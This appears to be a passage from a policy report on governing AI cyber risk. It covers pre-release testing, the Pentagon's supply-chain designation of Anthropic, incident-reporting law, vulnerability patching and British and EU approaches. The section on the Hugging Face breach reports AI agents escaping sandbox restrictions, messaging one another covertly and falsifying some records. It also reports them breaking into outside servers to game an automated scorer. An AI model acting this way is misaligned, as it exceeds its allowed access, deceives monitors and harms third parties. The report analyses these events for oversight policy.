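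The main objection is that a third developer in China would be outside the rule. How much that matters depends on how far behind it is. A rival four months behind can't take many customers during a one-month test, because the tested model will still be better when it is released. If the lag fell to a few weeks, the objection would be much stronger. The game also leaves out harm to people other than the developers, which is a reason to test even if the developers would earn less.

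Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as it becomes more expensive for companies. They do not ask for binding tests now, but recommend that the government prepare a plan for mandatory tests and information sharing in case voluntary sharing fails. Preparing the plan costs the industry almost nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski criticize regulators for concentrating on the terms of public release and paying too little attention to how companies contain their models. Better containment might slow some experiments, but it would not hold back a finished product, so it is one of the less burdensome ways to reduce the risk.

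AI companies disagree about how much regulation they want. OpenAI has asked for binding federal rules, which could make it safer for the company to test thoroughly but could also protect it from smaller competitors. If tests, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion, but 10 per cent for one that brings in $200 million. A rule that covers only the largest developers or the most capable models avoids most of this problem, though a small company with a highly capable model would still face the full cost.

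Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That example supports the view that companies can hold back a product without being forced to.

Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic provide more evidence for that view. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got round a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI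 had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Pauses in training probably reduce a company's lead more than a government review of the same length, because they stop some of the research as well as the sales. That makes it harder for the industry to claim that a 30-day review would cripple it. But these pauses followed alarming incidents or test results, and each company decided when to resume. They show that companies will stop after a scare, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would test for an extra month when nothing had gone wrong and a rival was about to release a model.

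### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Some critics worry more about officials using security powers against a company they dislike than about the powers' effect on the industry as a whole. Their best evidence is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although that dispute was about military uses of Claude, not hackers.

Before the dispute, Anthropic was a trusted supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous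 warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to remove its limits on Claude. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

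In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after they had already taken two of the three actions it covered. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

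On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The department did not need to show bad intentions, because the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation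 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. majority said it did not dispute the California decision. The broad ban on business with Anthropic is gone, but the Pentagon may still remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander can't rely on a system that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to tell contractors which AI they may use to do their work, unless the model ends up inside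 something the military depends on.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to any other developer that trains and updates its own model, since that developer could alter it too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. Officials worried about hackers want models that refuse dangerous requests, but a developer could now fear that a refusal in government work will count against it. Separate versions for government reduce this problem. For example, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations.

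The harm to Anthropic is hard to measure. The company told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, calling the risk "relatively contained" for a single company. The record share listing in November suggests Anthropic could bear the loss. A small developer that got most of its revenue from defence work might not survive a similar designation, so it would have more reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered.

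The dispute also matters for the cyber framework because the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, is part of the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that the NSA has treated Anthropic unfairly. But Anthropic has to trust an agency whose parent department called the company a security risk on grounds that one federal court found baseless, and other developers are probably aware of this.

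On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, claiming that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s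 Case Next?*).

Congress could settle the matter more directly. A forum post from July, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), reports that a defence spending bill would bar the government from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Under such a law, the Pentagon could still buy from other companies, but it would need evidence of a more serious problem than a failed negotiation to blacklist an American developer.

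## How can a country manage cyber risks it did not foresee?

Executive Order 14409 covers models that a developer is preparing to release to outsiders. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was mainly the work of a model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review before release would not have prevented it, however good the forecast behind the review.

### A breach that began in a test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company was training several research models for internal use in May and June. It ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can affect. For many tasks, it had also blocked internet access and communication between agents. The agents got around both restrictions by misusing a shared internal service. In July, OpenAI tested one of the models on ExploitGym, a very hard set of hacking tasks,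 with fewer safeguards than its public products. Agents that got stuck looked for help elsewhere.

The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
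| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then repairs the shared service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get back in touch with one another and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
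| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and trace the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Officials held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 for the 12 days to 8 July, while the agents that would cause the damage were working inside the company that developed the model.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, gives the best outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face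 mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Someone planning for AI cyber risk in 2025 would have been unlikely to anticipate that motive.

According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, so the harm to its users seems to have been small. An attacker who wanted to cause damage could have done much more with the same access.

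Other organisations have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has also disclosed an incident. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, or about 8 per cent. Government testers therefore need to contain models too, which a rule covering only companies would not require them to do.

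### The law that would have missed it

The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill on 23 July, but they had written it with other dangers in mind, and it probably doesn't cover the breach.

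U.S. Congress' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could still argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

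The bill counts a model's concealment of its actions from a monitoring system as an incident, even if nobody suffers a loss. If the exclusion did not apply, this part of the bill would fairly well fit the behaviour that Wijk and colleagues observed. They found that the agents successfully falsified records in about 7 per cent of transcripts, though only on a small scale.

The Homeland Security secretary could not close the gap alone. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, which might extend coverage to unreleased models. But the testing exclusion is in the definition of an incident, which only Congress could change. The bill was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported.

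Some exclusion is justified because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If every provoked failure counted as an incident, a company could reduce its incidents by testing less. But the exclusion could end as soon as a model accesses a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. Testers could then still provoke any behaviour in their own laboratory, and Hugging Face's case would count as an incident.

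The same problem can arise in any rule that describes a danger in detail. A rule about released models and malicious customers may fit the danger it was written for, but each added detail makes it more likely to miss a different one. It is safer to have at least one duty that applies whenever a model causes a specified result, such as entering a computer without permission, whatever the model's purpose or stage of development. Because such a duty begins only after something has gone wrong, the country also needs measures that work earlier.

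Some risks that are called unforeseen may have been foreseen by someone. Rosen and Covino had warned in *After Mythos*, a memo written while the White House was still considering its response to that model, that companies often use their most advanced models internally before or instead of releasing them. They noted that CAISI's agreements appeared to cover only models intended for release, and they recommended negotiating access to internal ones. Nobody with the power to close this gap in the rules had done so.

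### Reports of accidents and near misses

Rapid incident reporting is the cheapest measure that does not depend on a forecast. It should include near misses, which are events that could have caused damage but did not. The country has to define which events must be reported, set a deadline, and name an office with enough technical staff to understand the reports.

The reporting deadline makes a large difference. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If those 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. A 72-hour deadline would have required it by 30 June. A report on what the OpenAI team saw in late May could have reached officials about six weeks before the attack.

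A short deadline would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised the event as reportable. On-call staff saw the June alert and decided the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, although another team had noticed it in May. A duty to report "serious" events leaves this judgement to people who may know only some of the facts. A clear trigger would work better, such as requiring a report whenever an agent reaches a network that its operators had closed to it.

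Such a trigger will produce many reports, most of them about minor events. Officials could accept short reports at first and ask for more detail only when several companies describe the same pattern. Companies may fear that an honest report will lead to a lawsuit or help a competitor. The Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic reports from freedom-of-information laws. Companies that share information about ordinary cyber threats have had legal protection under a 2015 act, but National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted in July that the act's core protections were authorised only until 30 September 2026. Companies deciding whether to report a near miss need longer-lasting protection.

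After a serious incident, somebody outside the company should find out why it happened. METR's work at OpenAI shows the value and the weakness of doing this by invitation. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they corrected the natural guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers. But they had only six days on the premises. OpenAI set the period they could study, excluded the earlier incidents in training, and could remove nonpublic information from what they published. The investigators also disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right of access would not have had that worry.

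METR has since said that in a full investigation, investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most companies would volunteer far less access than that. METR also suggests that a narrower investigation could come first, so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

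### Containing a model that is under test

A containment standard would set minimum precautions for testing powerful models before anyone outside the developer has access to them. It might require that tests have no route to the internet unless a named person opens one, that separate tests share as few services as possible, and that someone on duty has the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and much more computing power to monitor its agents' written reasoning.

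Testers can leave monitoring on when they turn a model's refusals off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A customer who tried the same thing would therefore have faced more scrutiny than OpenAI's own agents did. A standard could require at least as much monitoring in the laboratory as in the product, which would use some computing power without limiting the test.

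Companies could also start with fewer agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and that many more joined the message board after new batches started on 10 and 11 July. If OpenAI had reviewed a sample of the first batch before starting the next, it would have had a reasonable chance of seeing the messages, since there were over a thousand within a few hours. Reviewing that much material takes time, though, and the investigators had to hand much of their reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

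Containment can fail because a model may be better at finding security flaws than the people who built its test environment. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, so a checklist of known weaknesses would have missed them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

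Part of the remedy is therefore to change how companies train and test agents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in forbidden ways. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198, some of which were impossible by mistake. Removing broken tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, would remove one reason to break out of the container, even if the container were no stronger.

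### Opening access in stages

When a developer gives a model to a few organisations first, an unexpected problem affects those organisations instead of millions of people. No one has to predict the problem for this staged access to work, but the early users need to look for problems and report them. The developer also needs to be able to withdraw the model, which rules out publishing its parameters.

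Anthropic expanded its own scheme on 6 October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers with different checks. The Defense tier covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. The Red Team tier is open only to organisations and also covers authorised attacks on their own or clients' systems. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet this group.

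Tiered access is more precise than the choice Washington faced in June between keeping Fable 5 available and withdrawing it from every foreigner. If the Red Team tier turns out to be riskier than expected, Anthropic can tighten that tier without changing the access of a hospital's security team. But thieves can steal a vetted user's account, and vetting favours organisations with enough staff to handle the paperwork. Staging access for outside users would also not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, because the model involved never left stage zero.

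### Emergency powers that run out

A government may need to stop something that no rule describes. A sensible law would give a named official the power to act on stated evidence, require the narrowest order that would work, and end the order after a fixed time unless the official justifies renewing it. A court or another agency would then review the decision. This would let officials act before they were certain while preventing a mistake from lasting indefinitely.

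The Kill Switch Act includes some safeguards. Its orders would have to be proportionate, and a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically, and the company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force throughout and have no end date, so the company would be responsible for getting a mistaken order lifted.

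Time limits can also fail. Officials may keep renewing an order with little thought, or a dangerous model may come back because someone missed a deadline. Review by a judge without technical help may add little. Rosen and Covino propose an emergency council that would meet when an incident passed a set severity level, supported by a reserve of experts who already had security clearance. This would give officials and courts someone to consult. But if the severity level were defined only for familiar kinds of incident, the council might not meet when it was most needed.

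No emergency power would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it was over by 13 July and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until a week later. An official can't order a company to stop something it has not noticed, so emergency powers depend on earlier reporting and monitoring.

### From a discovered flaw to a protected computer

Fixing flaws protects against attackers whether they are criminals, spies or a company's stray agents. The work has five steps:

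- Discovery: a person or a model finds what looks like a flaw.
- Validation: somebody checks that it is real, new and serious enough to matter.
- Disclosure: the finder tells the people who maintain the software, usually in private.
- Patch: the maintainers write a correction, test it and publish it.
- Installation: everyone who uses the software puts the correction on their own machines.

The slowest step in this chain limits the pace of the whole chain. Suppose a small software project gets eight reports of flaws a month and can fix ten, so it keeps up. A new model then raises the number of reports fivefold, to 40 a month. The project now fixes ten flaws a month instead of eight, an increase of only a quarter, and its backlog grows by 30 a month, reaching 360 after a year.

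The backlog also creates risk, because more people know about each unfixed flaw and an attacker with a similar model may find the same one. If maintainers work through reports in the order they arrive, a dangerous flaw can wait behind dozens of trivial ones. For example, a team that can fix ten flaws a month might have 200 reports, ten of which describe dangerous flaws. If the team worked in random order, the dangerous flaws would wait about ten months on average. Sorting the reports by severity first would let the team fix all ten within a month.

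Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first can therefore be more useful than finding more of them. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". He advised agencies to concentrate on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers have been shown to exploit. AI complicates this advice a little, because it can make a flaw more dangerous than it first appeared. Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run code.

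### Glasswing's long list

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners Mythos-class models to search their own software, is the largest public experiment with this chain. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported more than ten thousand serious flaws and said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

The clearest figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself and for which it keeps a public ledger. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that as of May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, or about 0.6 per cent. The totals may not count the same thing, but the fixes are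 easier to compare, and they rose by only 120 in over five months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the source of the November analysis, adds that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes since September.

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its figure of 0.6 per cent probably understates the progress on repairs. Many of the findings may not be worth a maintainer's time. Anthropic counts about 5,500 verified flaws from its own scanning, and the 217 recorded fixes are about 4 per cent of those. The ledger may also omit some fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and software makers usually publish an entry when they have a fix. But even if there were a few times as many fixes, most of the verified flaws would remain unfixed.

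Some of that work is checking Anthropic's reports. The company claims that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real, but the maintainers of curl decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about their software did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, with unusually well-examined code, so the general rate may be different, and some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs. Still, more than half the reports took up the maintainers' time without improving security. In its May report, as quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

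The partners have done better with their own software. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 patches had come out by October for these flaws and the ones Anthropic found itself, and that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, though a single patch can correct several. A large company can order its engineers to fix the flaws it finds, while an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer with another job.

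More than 33,000 of these flaws are of high or critical severity. Even if every patch had fixed one of them, over 70 per cent would still have been open. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because most partners did not answer the survey. About 200 organisations had access by June, so this is plausible if the others resemble the 33 that answered. However, the organisations with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

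Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw, but less reason to withhold totals that would show how long serious flaws remain at each step. A government could use those totals to decide where to spend its money.

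More reassuringly, VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Glasswing has probably helped fix some flaws before anyone used them, but nobody can say how many of the other 440 an attacker would ever have found.

### What Gold Eagle adds

The order of 2 June also told the Treasury to work with the Pentagon and Homeland Security to set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. In EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, the White House promised to patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive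 data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

In August, CISA and the Treasury added software that takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that qualify then go into CISA's existing system for private disclosure to software makers. Duplicates are a real problem. Anthropic's ledger had 1,654 of them by November, nearly eight times the number of findings fixed. If Anthropic, OpenAI, banks and the Pentagon all scan the same popular software, one clearinghouse can spare the software's maintainers from reading four reports of the same flaw.

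Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the scheme to help organisations decide what to fix first. The little public evidence since then supports them. In late October, Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. That figure describes intake capacity, and MeriTalk's account of his speech includes no figure for flaws repaired.

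Gold Eagle works mainly on validation and disclosure. If it sorts flaws well, maintainers will work on the right ones, but they won't have more time to fix them. A government that wanted more patches could pay maintainers of important open-source software or lend them engineers. It could also ask AI companies to send a proposed fix with each report, although the maintainers would still have to test it.

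### Is ordinary security enough?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks much of the alarm about AI hides a failure to take familiar security measures. McKinney and Python (2026) argue in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that AI companies neglected basic precautions in their tests, and that these precautions would probably have prevented the breaches. They add that the companies detected most of the incidents only long afterwards. Gazlay similarly says that in ordinary attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, intruders are "still just walking in" with tools they already know.

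The Five Eyes partners warned in June that widely available models capable of serious attacks were months away. This conflicts with EFF's view less than it seems to, because EFF is discussing which defences work and the intelligence agencies are discussing how long people have to put them in place. If familiar practices stop most attacks and time is short, the sensible course is to adopt them quickly. The warning has held up fairly well so far. By November, Google had found a criminal operation that turned new patches into attacks without human direction.

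EFF is mostly right about the Hugging Face breach. The agents used unknown flaws, but OpenAI had two months of warning signs, and a stricter ban on internet access or stopping in June would probably have prevented it. EFF's argument is weaker when an attacker uses an unknown flaw against an organisation that has done everything asked of it. According to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*, researchers reported in October that someone had broken into a fully patched device of a type that many organisations use for remote access. One of the three flaws involved still had no fix.

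Familiar security practices can help against unforeseen risks because an attack has several stages. Suppose an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of getting into a network and, once inside, an 80 per cent chance of reaching something valuable. The attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Now suppose AI discovers a new flaw that makes entry certain, but the organisation has divided its network so that an intruder has only a 30 per cent chance of reaching something valuable. The attack now succeeds 30 per cent of the time, even though nobody has patched the flaw. Gazlay recommends dividing networks in this way, checking identities more strictly and monitoring the data that leaves important systems.

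EFF does not explain why so many organisations still lack these basics after decades of advice. For many of them the reason is often a lack of money, but that can't be the reason for AI companies.

### Organisations that cannot patch quickly

CISA now gives federal agencies as little as three days to deal with flaws that attackers are already using, as in an October order reported in Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). A rural hospital can rarely act that fast. It can't switch off a scanner while patients are waiting, its supplier may have to approve any software change, and one technician may look after all its systems. A water company has similar trouble updating pumps that run day and night. Small banks often depend on outside suppliers for their core systems, and Mondaq's *White House Launches "GOLD EAGLE" AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*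 points out that a flaw at any of those suppliers can put the whole institution at risk.

Delays in installing security patches become more dangerous as attackers get faster. Suppose patches are released at random times and a hospital installs them every 90 days. If attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for an average of 20 days per flaw. If they need only one day, the average rises to 44 days. Installing patches every 30 days would reduce it to 14 days, below the original 20. A hospital can therefore benefit from installing patches sooner even if it doesn't meet the federal deadline.

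Some organisations wait much longer than 90 days. According to Hacktron's *October's Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On*, the maker of Plex, a popular media server, released a fix for four flaws in early August, and CISA added them to its list of flaws under attack on 20 October. The August fix protected anyone who had installed it from that attack, but more work on discovery, validation or disclosure would not have helped those who had not installed it.

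Executive Order 14409 offers such organisations help getting powerful models. A model can help them read an alert at night or find machines they have forgotten about. But they mostly run software that others wrote, so they can't fix the flaws a model finds in it. They would benefit more from suppliers that deliver tested updates automatically and a shared regional team that can install them.

If a machine can't be updated, its operator can disconnect it from the internet, limit which other computers can reach it, and keep backups that an intruder can't alter. An organisation can do most of this within months, whereas replacing an old scanner or control system can take years. A government that accepts the Five Eyes' timing should pay for these measures first, starting with the hospitals and utilities whose equipment can be reached from the internet.

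## What have other governments done differently?

Most governments that want to control frontier AI are trying to regulate companies based in another country. The British and German governments, for example, have hospitals, banks and power grids to protect, but they have much less influence over the leading developers than the US government does. How much a government can do depends on what it can measure, what it can compel developers to do, and whether they are based in its country.

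| | What it can measure | What it can compel | Leading developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unreleased models, through voluntary review | Little under the 2026 order, much more under export law | Most of them |
| United Kingdom | Unreleased models, if the developer and Washington agree | Security measures and incident reports from essential services | None under British ownership |
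| European Union | Covered models on the EU market | Tests, documents, changes to a model, withdrawal and fines | A few, behind the leaders |
| China | Models offered to the Chinese public | Assessments before launch, and fast reports of flaws and incidents | Several, some months behind the best American ones |

### Britain tests by invitation

The British government set up AISI in 2023. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government AI body in the world. AISI routinely tests advanced models before release, but only with the developers' agreement, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Developers benefit because a skilled outside team may find dangers they missed, and customers probably trust a government laboratory's findings more than a company's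 own.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. By 25 September Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

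A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but Business Standard called it a change. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the American tests came first that time or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

The interruption lasted a few weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes this as a reversal of the White House ban, which he had lobbied against. The loss of access probably did little damage, but it showed that AISI needs a foreign government's consent as well as a company's. The order of testing also matters, because if American officials used their full 30 days and the developer released the model the next morning, British testers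 would get it no earlier than everyone else.

### What ministers promised in October

In the same speech, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", as quoted in Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Britain has no AI law that would let him stop a release.

His firmest promise concerned the government's own systems, where ministers plan to build on two pilot schemes that used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws. More tentatively, the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, consider how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

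Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

That was a fair description of the Bill at the time. The Bill updates 2018 security rules for essential services, and 12 regulators apply those rules in their own sectors, according to a government statement published by UK Parliament. When an MP asked in March whether the Bill's reporting rules would capture failures of autonomous systems, Narayan's answer was about reports from providers of essential services (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If a stray agent broke into a British hospital, the hospital might have to report the break-in,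 but the agent's developer would not have to.

A week after the speech, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. People disagree about how far the amendment reaches. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) claims that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary.

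Both descriptions could be accurate if the power is broad but rarely applies. When MPs debated the Bill in late November, one asked for an example of what this clause would capture, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller has an interest in stricter rules on monitoring agents because his company, HelmGuard, works in this field, but a clause without a ready example is hard for anyone to prepare for.

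On Miller's account, most of Polo's objection still holds. Officials could question a developer after an incident but could not make it test a model, report a near miss or delay a release. Britain has some means of enforcing such a power, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have staff and customers there.

### The European Union's published law

The EU has less experience of testing frontier models than Britain but much more legal power. Its AI Act sets special duties for any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which broadly means a model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks, and can then argue that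 the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's test results and number of users.

This combination avoids some of the problems of a compute threshold alone. The Commission could designate a small but capable model below the threshold, like o1-mini, though it would first have to notice the model.

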